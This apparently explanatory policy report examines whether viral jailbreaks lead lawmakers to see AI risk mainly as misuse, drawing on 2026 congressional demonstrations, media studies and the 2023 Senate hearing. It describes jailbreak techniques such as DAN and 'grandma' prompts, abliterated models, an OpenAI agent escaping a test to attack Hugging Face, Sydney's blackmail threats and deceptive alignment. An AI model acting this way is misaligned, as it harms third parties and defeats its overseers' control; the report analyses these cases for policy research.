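# Do viral jailbreaks lead policymakers to treat AI risk mainly as misuse?

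## What is a jailbreak, and what is it said to do to AI policy?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do something its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. In a standard example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, then explains it when the user rewords the request. Users have shared such exchanges since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2026, members of the US Congress watched live demonstrations of AI models answering questions about bombings and kidnappings.

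One claim is that these demonstrations lead officials and the public to think the main task of AI safety is to stop people from getting harmful content or capabilities out of AI systems. This report calls that the misuse-centred view. According to the claim, this view draws attention away from the worry that AI systems may themselves act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. The claim is hard to test partly because journalists and officials use "jailbroken" for at least three different things.

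### The basic terms

A shop might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it never to reveal staff discount codes. A customer who keeps rewording the request until the chatbot reveals a code has jailbroken it. The safeguards are everything the shop and the model's developer rely on to stop that customer: training the model to decline, filtering its messages, setting rules about who may use it, and monitoring what it does. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as when the shop pays someone to try to extract the codes before launch.

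*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two red-teaming efforts with opposite results. In January 2026 the developer Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours, had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. Three months later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

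Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally. For example, a thief might have a shop's chatbot write fake delivery notices to collect card numbers. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. If the shop set up the chatbot to keep customers satisfied, it might respond to a question about a parcel's location by promising a refund that the shop does not offer and the customer did not request. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The shop example has to be fictional here. A purchasing agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps placing orders after the shop has closed its account, and nobody can find all the copies.

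Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use similar definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review produced for governments with help from more than 100 experts. Their example of misalignment is a real incident in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which neither its developer nor the user had wanted. The review's chapter on risks covers malicious use in one section and loss of control in another, on malfunctions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find the same division across the literature, which commonly sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks (from AI's wider effects on society). They add that writers on loss of control usually have misaligned systems in mind.

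The categories can overlap, however. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. They also leave open whose intentions determine whether a system is misaligned. Depending on the context, they may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. With a jailbreak, the developer and the user want opposite things, so whether the system counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions are considered.

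### Three things that go by the name "jailbroken AI"

In the strict sense, a jailbreak is a user tricking a chatbot that a company hosts. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, tried this on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, all four platforms produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO staff got past these safeguards with techniques already in common use. None of the information was new, but the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Because the company runs the model in such cases, it can fix the weakness or shut out the user once it learns of the problem.

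On April 22, 2026, members of the House of Representatives saw something different at a closed briefing by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico story by Dana Nickel reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, reports that the presenters compared ordinary "censored" models with "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that produces refusals. When asked to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, the censored model declined and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

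Someone makes a model of this kind by altering its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that some developers publish for download, rather than by tricking it. The altered model then answers whoever asks. A company that hosts a chatbot can patch it overnight, but it cannot patch a copy on a stranger's computer. News reports rarely distinguish between altering a model and tricking it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described the models in the same briefing as ones that people had "manipulated to bypass" their guardrails, which suggests trickery. NCITE (2026), in its own account of another Capitol Hill demonstration that September, described "unrestricted" models and filed the page under both "abliterated AI" and "jailbroken AI".

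"Jailbreak" is also used when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own, break rules unprompted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *大模型开始卷越狱了* (爱范儿, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, uses 越狱, the ordinary Chinese word for a jailbreak, for this attack and a series of similar escapes by models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers. English-language headlines tended to use "rogue". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw the attack as the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario.

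That label is probably too strong for what happened. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, warns that loose phrases make people misunderstand each other, and uses the Hugging Face attack to separate several kinds of event. Breaking into someone else's system and breaking out of a test have both occurred. Full escape, the closest to loss of control in the strict sense, is still hypothetical in Sourbut's account.

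These differences matter for policy because who is to blame changes from case to case. When a user tricks a chatbot, the blame falls on the user and on the company whose safeguards failed. When someone removes a model's refusals, it falls on that person and perhaps on the developer who published the weights. When an agent leaves a test environment on its own, there is no hostile user to blame. A politician who has heard about "jailbroken AI" may have any of these three cases in mind.

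### The claim in four links

Spelled out, the claim is a causal chain:

1. A demonstration reaches policymakers.
2. They read it as a story about bad actors.
3. That reading shapes the remedies they choose.
4. Misalignment then gets less attention than it otherwise would.

A chain like this is less certain than any one of its links. Someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier links held, would have to give the whole chain about 24 per cent. The links also call for different kinds of evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests on opposing sides of the debate about existential risk from AI disagreed about causes and forecasts, but seldom about present facts. The paper notes that collecting data can resolve a dispute about facts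 and a critical test can resolve one about causal beliefs, whereas a dispute about definitions needs translation between the parties. Whether a demonstration reached an official is a question of fact. Most of the other links are causal, though the middle of the chain also involves a dispute about definitions.

Hearing transcripts, briefing notes and official documents that cite a particular jailbreak would confirm that demonstrations reach policymakers, and the absence of such citations from the files behind a law would count against it. The April and September briefings and GAO's tests leave little doubt that demonstrations reached the US Congress in 2026. But researchers and auditors staged all of these for an official audience, so they do not establish that a screenshot shared on social media has any comparable effect. The claim about viral jailbreaks needs evidence of that too.

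The main evidence of how policymakers interpret a demonstration is what they say afterwards, especially about who is to blame. After the April briefing, Representative Andy Ogles said that easy access to the tools raised the odds that "the wrong person gets their hands on this". Representative August Pfluger focused on the guardrails that AI is supposed to have. Both remarks fit the claim, but they are weak evidence for it, because a counterterrorism centre chose the examples and its audience might have talked about terrorists after any presentation it gave. A better test would be an experiment that showed officials or voters the same jailbreak with different explanations, or with none, and asked them what problem it revealed. If people who saw it without commentary said that developers cannot make their models behave as intended, this part of the claim would be in doubt.

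Showing that a jailbreak changed which remedy policymakers chose requires comparing their proposals before and after it. If a legislator saw a jailbreak, cited it, and added rules on content filters or user access that earlier drafts lacked, that would be good evidence. If the rules were already in the draft, the jailbreak was only an illustration. The Axios story reports that committee members left the April briefing with "new urgency on regulating AI", which describes a stronger wish to act without specifying what they wanted to do. That June, after a jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a remedy aimed directly at access.

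An official could see jailbreaks purely as a misuse problem and still vote for measures that also address misalignment. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer for policymakers from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes jailbreaks as dangerous because rogue actors can use them to extract dangerous knowledge and adversaries can use them to hijack AI agents inside business or government systems. That summary leaves out models that misbehave without an attacker. Yet the explainer recommends independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and tax credits for work that includes alignment research, all of which would also help against misalignment.

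The last link is crowding out, meaning that greater attention to misuse reduces attention to misalignment. It is the hardest link to test because nobody can observe how much attention misalignment would have received without the jailbreaks. Counting mentions of misalignment in hearings will not establish crowding out, since a low count may have been low all along, and a rising count might otherwise have risen faster. Comparing people randomly shown a jailbreak with people who were not would help, as would comparing similar legislatures of which only one had a demonstration. If concern about both risks rises together after a jailbreak, the overall claim fails at this link even if the earlier links hold. Policymakers could then think about jailbreaks entirely in terms of misuse without becoming less concerned about other risks.

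### Security hole or failure of training?

The claim assumes that officials who see a jailbreak will think of bad actors. They might, but specialists draw two different lessons from the same jailbreak, and only one of those lessons focuses on the attacker.

On one reading a jailbreak is a security hole. The ARI explainer builds the case from a simple picture. A model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs learns a boundary between the two from examples, and a chatbot likewise learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. No set of examples covers every possible input, so the boundary is always somewhat wrong, and a determined attacker can search for the places where it is wrong. Efforts to fix this have gone badly. The explainer quotes Nicholas Carlini, a specialist at Anthropic, to the effect that ten years and more than 9,000 papers on the problem got nowhere. It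 follows that a successful jailbreak is no surprise. CNAS therefore advises officials to rank jailbreaks by severity, asking how many kinds of request one works on, whether it lasts through long tasks, how dangerous the material it releases is, and how many people can reproduce it. (Ben Hayum wrote both papers, so they count as one voice.)

The remedy that goes with this reading is to put several imperfect barriers in a row, as security engineers do elsewhere. ARI calculates that if each of five barriers stops 90 per cent of attacks and they fail independently, only 0.001 per cent of attacks get through all five. The figure depends heavily on the barriers failing independently. An attack designed to beat one filter may well beat a similar filter behind it, and the explainer itself mentions research that targeted layered defences.

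The weakness that jailbreaks exploit comes from training, and the explanation for it doesn't depend on an attacker. ARI explains that jailbreaks work by putting a model in unfamiliar circumstances, where it has had less training against harmful output. Ordinary use produces unfamiliar circumstances too. A hostile user looks for gaps in the training on purpose, but a customer with an odd request, or an agent in the middle of a long task, might encounter one by accident. The security reading explains why jailbreaks exist and gives sensible advice about attackers, but it offers no reason to think that only attackers will encounter the flaw.

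On the rival reading, developers wanted a model that would refuse to help with a bomb however anyone asked, but they got one that refuses only when people ask in familiar ways. The two look the same in everyday use, and a jailbreak reveals the difference. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with the same structure and no attacker. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a rule that gave the intended result throughout training but not once the coin moved. If refusal training goes wrong in this way, training for honesty or for obedience to shutdown orders might too, and those failures would bear directly on loss of control.

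*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) analyses jailbreaks using mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let H be the safety goals that people intended and A the safety goals that the model acquired. A jailbreak could indicate that I(H; A) is low, meaning that the model learned the goals in a brittle or incomplete form, so that another goal, such as following instructions, easily overrides them. The paper also considers deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is being observed. Its behaviour under observation would then reveal little about its real goals, and its behaviour when it detects no observer would reveal much more. A jailbreak might work by changing the model's assessment of its situation.

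A successful jailbreak alone cannot show whether the cause was brittle learning or deception. Showing deception would require evidence that the model's response depended on whether it appeared to be under observation.

A more basic objection, which applies even to the milder version, is that the harmful aim in a jailbreak belongs to the user. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar with forged papers has been careless, but that doesn't mean the locksmith wanted to rob the house. Similarly, a model that gives in to a hostile user has shown that it is easy to fool or pressure, which reveals nothing about what it would do if left alone. A successful jailbreak is evidence of bad aims only to the extent that it is more likely when a model's aims are bad than when they are good. CNAS holds that every model is vulnerable in principle. If so, a persistent enough attacker will eventually jailbreak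 any model, whether its aims are good or bad, and success alone hardly favours either hypothesis.

This objection shows that a jailbreak is not enough to infer that a system has hostile aims. It is weaker against the narrower claim that training did not reliably instil the behaviour developers wanted, because that claim is not about the system's own aims. Whether such a failure counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition, since a chatbot that helps a would-be bomber is following the user's intentions but not the developer's. Bengio and colleagues' glossary permits either answer, although it lists resistance to malicious users separately, under robustness. The rest of the disagreement can be tested. If models that are easier to jailbreak also misbehave more when nobody is attacking them, jailbreaks are a useful warning about misalignment. If the two are unrelated, it is better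 to treat jailbreaks as a security problem.

When the "jailbroken AI" is an agent that broke out of a test unprompted, the objection about hostile users does not apply. People still disagree about such cases. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organisation Palisade Research, said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the OpenAI models understood they were not supposed to break out and "did it anyway". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Even on Woodward's account, the agent cheated at its task by attacking a company that OpenAI had not meant it to touch. This counts as misalignment as defined above, because the developer did not intend it.

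A model with its refusals removed is at the other extreme. It fails to refuse because someone disabled its refusals, so its behavior provides almost no evidence about what the unaltered model would do on its own. NCITE showed Congress this kind of model in April 2026. Members who talked about bad actors afterward had drawn the conclusion that the demonstration best supported.

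## How could one demonstration change which risks policymakers put first?

A legislator who watches a chatbot plan a kidnapping may forget it within a week. For the demonstration to change which AI risks that legislator puts first, something has to prolong its effect or spread it to other people. Political scientists, psychologists and media researchers have proposed several explanations of how this can happen, most of them decades before ChatGPT. The explanations differ on how much effect a single event can have. Most could explain why officials worry more about misuse, but few give a reason to expect officials to worry less about misalignment.

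### Repetition in the news

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues gain the attention of the public and officials. The idea comes from a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and found that the answers closely matched the issues in the local news. They argued in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) that readers judge an issue's importance partly by how much information a story gives and where it appears.

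If jailbreaks influence policymakers through agenda setting, concern about misuse should rise and fall with the amount of coverage, and one screenshot should have very little effect. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* attributes the effect to "a very large number of messages" on the same general issue. A viral jailbreak would then matter mainly by starting a long run of stories. Evidence that officials' concern jumped while coverage stayed flat, or didn't change despite heavy coverage, would count against this account. Closed briefings like the one in April 2026 bypass the news, so their effects need another explanation.

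Misuse gets a lot of news coverage. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to list the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and it found at least one harm in 12,385 articles. Misuse appeared in 31 per cent of the American articles and 39 per cent of the Australian ones, with the other countries in between. It was the most common category in Australia, Britain, India and Israel, while socioeconomic and environmental harms came first in the United States and South Africa. The category closest to misalignment, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in at most 21.4 per cent of any country's articles.

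These categories are too broad to show much about jailbreaks. Misuse came up most often in right-leaning American outlets, in 43.1 per cent of articles, but in some of those the complaint was that the government might use AI to push a left-wing agenda. The researchers' examples of system failure include a complaint about jailbreaks, made in left-leaning outlets, that ChatGPT relies on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". When right-leaning outlets covered system failure, they emphasised human extinction and loss of control.

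*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider study by the same team, started from 42,853 articles in 27 countries and used six risk categories of its own. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. Content safety ranked third, behind societal and legal risks, though it should have ranked first if the press saw AI mainly as a content-moderation problem. Both studies drew on the same news database for the same period, so they are not independent evidence. Neither measured what jailbreaks added to the coverage.

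In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three readers divided up the pieces and noted whether risk was central to each argument. In 31 pieces, the main concern was a short-term risk, defined as a concrete problem such as racial bias in police software. Another 11 focused on long-term risk, defined as hypothetical or existential dangers, and 32 had no central argument about risk. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. Most of the politicians' pieces did not focus on risk.

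That pattern fits the idea that politicians get their view of AI risk from other people. It gives little support to crowding out, because pieces about both short-term and long-term risks became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, though the short-term ones increased much faster. But the sample is small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. "Short-term" also covers much more than misuse.

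### Disasters, symbols and personal experience

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and gives advocates of a policy an opening. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that Kingdon used it for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience.

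Birkland limits focusing events to disasters such as the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents he studied in *After Disaster* (1997). These events are rare and harmful, they hit a particular community, and officials and the public learn of them at the same time. They also take the main political actors by surprise, so a planned protest rally does not qualify. Most jailbreaks do not meet these criteria. They are common and usually hurt nobody, and researchers or auditors arranged the ones that Congress saw in 2026.

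Jailbreaks fit the two meanings that Birkland wants to drop. Representative Garbarino's exchange with a model about kidnapping at the April briefing was a personal experience. A jailbreak that spreads as a screenshot is closer to a symbol. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. He thought that such symbols catch on because they express something people already sense, and that they reinforce a change more often than they start one.

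If a jailbreak works as a symbol, like the CAT scanner, it should catch on among officials who already fear terrorists and hackers. Jailbreaks would then illustrate a concern that has other causes, a weaker role than the claim gives them. There is some sign that the concern came first. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study of news from before ChatGPT, in which cybercrime and cyberwar already formed one of four main groups of AI-related risks. It would be evidence against the symbol account if a legislature that had shown no interest in misuse took it up straight after a jailbreak and stayed with it. Birkland looked for the effects of disasters over the following two years, which is a sensible period here too.

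In Kingdon's model, a law requires three things that usually develop separately to come together, so attention alone is not enough. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the three as streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should address. In the policy stream, experts develop and compare proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. When all three favour action, a window opens briefly, and advocates who have been waiting with a proposal try to get it passed.

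A jailbreak can give policymakers a problem to solve, but they tend to choose a remedy that somebody has already prepared. This favors access restrictions and content rules, because governments have long experience with both. It is harder to write a law requiring an AI system to have the right aims, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Even so, the model doesn't imply that jailbreaks must lead to misuse remedies. An advocate with a bill to fund alignment research could use the same opening, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation did with its proposed tax credits. The model would predict poorly if officials regularly responded to jailbreaks with remedies that nobody had proposed before.

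Theories of this kind explain past events better than they predict future ones. Birkland acknowledges that nobody can tell how much attention a focusing event will attract until its effects appear. If a theory can explain both a jailbreak that changed the law and one that changed nothing, it is hard to refute unless someone states in advance which jailbreaks should matter.

### The same jailbreak with a different culprit

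Attention to AI safety could rise without anyone settling what the danger is. Agenda-setting research had a similar gap. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how the field expanded from studying which issues people notice to also studying which features of an issue stand out, which brought it closer to research on framing. Framing means presenting an issue so that one cause, one culprit and one kind of remedy stand out.

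In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it may not do all four. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

A jailbreak easily fits that template as a story about misuse. The problem is that a dangerous person has obtained dangerous instructions. The cause is whoever wrote the prompt, perhaps with help from a careless company, and the remedy is better filters or a check on who is using the model. But a reporter could present the same facts as a failure of training, in which case the developer is to blame and the remedy might be stricter testing before release.

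Entman stresses that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. If a news item about a would-be bomber and a chatbot never mentions how the model was supposed to behave, viewers have little reason to consider that models might misbehave on their own, even if the item doesn't deny it.

The best-known evidence that framing works is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as 400 people dying. This large effect came from describing the same choice in two ways, whereas a jailbreak would have to change which danger people have in mind.

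Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas. A homeland security committee may see an attacker in any story about AI. If framing matters, the explanation officials hear in the experiment proposed earlier should affect which remedy they prefer. If the explanation has no effect, their preference probably comes from beliefs they already held.

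Several practical features of jailbreaks make it easier to present AI risk as misuse. The whole exchange fits on a phone screen. A presenter can usually repeat a working prompt in front of an audience, and nobody needs technical training to see that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb. The user's request also makes the harmful intent clear.

Misalignment can be vivid too. A screenshot of the chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user is as striking as one of any jailbreak, and the Hugging Face attack had a real victim, which few jailbreaks do. These features should help misalignment get news coverage, since Birkland notes that journalists favour events with striking images and sympathetic victims. But misalignment is harder to produce on demand than a jailbreak. If a researcher builds a scenario in which a model misbehaves, critics can object that the scenario caused the behaviour.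 The audience also has to know what the developer intended before it can see that anything went wrong. The coin experiment, for example, looks dull to anyone who doesn't know why the agent went to the wrong place. Full loss of control has not happened, so there is no real case to show.

### From a memorable example to a shared belief

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It is often a reasonable guide, since common things tend to come to mind easily, but other things also affect what people remember, and this leads to systematic mistakes. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give the example of suicides at Christmas. American newspapers ran stories every year that gave the impression that the rate rose sharply,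 when it was not unusually high.

Public records of AI failures have a similar weakness. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports, with the collision reports that California requires companies to file. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, so the media-based count accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the month-to-month variation in reported collisions. Allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199.

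Abraham and colleagues say that the database contains too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones. A harmless jailbreak that went viral might be included because of the publicity, but most minor incidents are missing. No regulator collects jailbreak reports in the way California collects collision reports, so nobody can make the same comparison for jailbreaks.

If the heuristic applies to officials, those who have just seen a jailbreak should rate an AI-assisted attack as more likely than similar colleagues who haven't. Finding the same estimates in both groups would count against this. The heuristic gives no reason to expect anyone to think misalignment is less likely after seeing a jailbreak. Thinking of one kind of AI disaster might even make other kinds easier to imagine.

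Kuran and Sunstein argue that when many people use this shortcut at once, they can set off an availability cascade, in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they lack information and assume that others know better. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. People who already know a lot about the subject may not be swayed at all.

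Information can seem more authoritative as it spreads. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database stated in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian called the finding a study in a headline.

Cascades often have promoters, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. In one common pattern, an interest group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies, and journalists spread the message further. An organisation that brings altered models to Capitol Hill is doing something similar. Kuran and Sunstein think many such campaigners, perhaps most, believe their own warnings, and that their campaigns sometimes draw attention to serious problems that people had ignored.

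The theory of availability cascades comes closer than the others to explaining how attention to one danger could suppress discussion of another, but the people it describes falling silent are those who think the danger is exaggerated. Kuran and Sunstein argue that every availability cascade brings with it an "unavailability cascade", in which dissenting voices gradually disappear from public discussion. In their example of the scare over toxic waste at Love Canal, a resident who thought the press was overreacting would have met fewer and fewer neighbours willing to agree. The equivalent in AI policy is an expert who thinks the danger from jailbreaks is exaggerated. Someone who worries about misalignment does not contradict the popular belief and has no obvious reason to keep quiet.

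A cascade would lower the priority of misalignment only if worrying about it became embarrassing in itself. Kuran and Sunstein allow for this, noting that the same process can make people dismiss a serious danger. It would show if officials admitted concerns about misalignment in private but avoided them in public. If they speak about misalignment as freely after a wave of jailbreaks as before, there is no such cascade.

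### Limited time, and what crowding out requires

The strongest reason to expect crowding out is that institutions have limited time. Much of the research on this comes from the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. Specialist committees and agencies can work on many issues at once, but a president or a full legislature has to take up big issues more or less in turn. Birkland notes that a focusing event can move an issue from the specialists to the national leadership. (The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis applies a similar idea to individual minds.)

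Jailbreaks should therefore crowd out misalignment most at the top of government, where time is shortest, and least in a committee that can add another hearing. Even at the top, they might take time from an unrelated subject, such as farm subsidies, instead of from misalignment. If attention to misuse and misalignment rose together where time was shortest, that would be evidence against this explanation.

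Totals and shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hours of hearings on AI in the year before a jailbreak goes viral and 20 hours in the year after.

| Subject of hearings | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4 hours (40%) | 12 hours (60%) |
| Misalignment | 2 hours (20%) | 3 hours (15%) |
| Other AI issues | 4 hours (40%) | 5 hours (25%) |
| Total | 10 hours | 20 hours |

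Misuse's share of legislators' time rose from 40 to 60 per cent, which supports the idea that they now treat AI safety mainly as misuse. Misalignment's share fell from 20 to 15 per cent, but legislators spent 50 per cent more time on it than before. Misalignment was therefore not crowded out, since that would require a fall in the amount of attention it received.

Shares matter more when the total is fixed. If the legislature had $100 million for AI safety research and split it in proportion to hearing time, funding for misalignment research would fall from $20 million to $15 million, even though the topic received more hours of hearings. Anyone who claims crowding out therefore has to say whether misalignment lost hearing time, staff, funding or legislation.

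Crowding out means that misalignment gets fewer hours than it would have without the jailbreak, so the rise from two hours to three does not disprove it. Interest in misalignment may already have been growing and would have reached five hours without the jailbreak, in which case the jailbreak reduced the time by two hours. If it would have stayed at two hours, the jailbreak added one. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because interest might have been fading anyway.

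Comparing similar legislatures gives an estimate of that number. Suppose that in a legislature that never saw the jailbreak, hearings on misalignment rose from two hours to four over the same two years. That is an increase of two hours, compared with one hour in the legislature that saw it, which suggests that the jailbreak reduced hearings on misalignment by one hour. If the legislature that never saw it had stayed at two hours, the same calculation would suggest that the jailbreak added one hour. The method assumes that hearing time would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both legislatures. It also requires a legislature where the jailbreak made no impression, which may be hard to find because screenshots spread easily across borders.

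## What did governments take from the first viral jailbreaks?

From December 2022, ChatGPT users on Reddit and other forums traded "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told the chatbot to play a character called DAN who had no rules. Anyone could copy one and try it, and when OpenAI blocked a version, users wrote another. The "grandma exploit" of spring 2023 spread mainly through screenshots. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) describes how users asked a chatbot to pretend to be a grandmother telling a bedtime story about how to make a bomb. Many of the people posting these jailbreaks were hobbyists showing off funny or disturbing results.

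One viral chatbot of the period misbehaved without that kind of trick. In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, internally named Sydney. Within days they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. The New York Times published a long exchange in which Sydney told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The *International AI Safety Report*'s example of misalignment is a blackmail threat from the same chatbot.

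Users provoked Sydney to some extent. Roose had invited it to describe its "shadow self", and a student had extracted its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them. But nobody had asked it to try to break up Roose's marriage, and many readers saw a system behaving strangely by itself. Sydney is therefore a useful test of whether viral examples make officials worry about bad actors whatever the example shows. If the content matters, Sydney should have made them worry about systems that misbehave unprompted.

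The Sydney episode's clearest effect on policy was that Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and critic of the AI industry, gave up most of his technical writing to work on policy. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded him telling a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had "radically changed the shape of [his] own life" because of Sydney. Marcus had expected the chatbot to make things up, but he was surprised that Microsoft left it on the market after Roose's article, since Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot Tay, and Meta its Galactica model, when they caused trouble.

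Marcus told the Sydney story in answer to a question from Senator Cory Booker about a few companies dominating AI, and he used it mainly to make a point about corporate power. Booker then put the same question to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. No senator mentioned Sydney during the hearing, even though Marcus had told them about this viral case of misalignment.

### What the senators talked about

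Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing on May 16, 2023, began it by playing a recording of what sounded like his own opening remarks. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

Making that recording didn't require getting past any safeguards, so it wasn't a jailbreak, and neither were the other examples senators brought. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and it directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Mazie Hirono mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had gone viral. These were still vivid demonstrations of the kind that should matter according to agenda-setting and availability theories.

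The word "jailbreak" came up once, when Blumenthal noted that Marcus had spoken of self-awareness and self-learning, added that "we're talking about the potential for jail breaks", and asked how soon this new kind of AI would be practical. Blumenthal may have meant an AI system breaking out rather than a user getting around its rules. Marcus answered the part about self-awareness, and nobody returned to jailbreaks.

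Even so, some senators described the danger as misuse. Late in the hearing, Blumenthal said they had been discussing "bad guys or certain bad actors manipulating AI to do harm". Peter Welch also spoke of a big fear of what bad actors would do without rules. Viral jailbreaks are unlikely to explain this, since nobody at the hearing had described one.

Social media is a more likely source. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Chris Coons all brought up Congress's failure to regulate it. Durbin listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales as the results. Several senators asked whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would also protect AI companies. People who start from that experience will tend to see a chatbot as one more source of harmful content. Altman objected that "this is not social media", but when Hirono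 later asked him which requests GPT-4 refuses, his examples were violence, self-harm and adult content.

Senator Josh Hawley gave a broader list of the harms they had covered: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. The list did not include jailbreaks or loss of control.

John Kennedy did raise extinction, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, "intentionally or unintentionally", and to propose remedies. Altman recommended licences for the most capable systems, independent audits, and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research.

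Blumenthal's exchange with Altman went very differently. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. The warning was much closer to loss of control than to unemployment, but the senior senator took it to be about work, so if another issue drew attention away from loss of control here, it was jobs.

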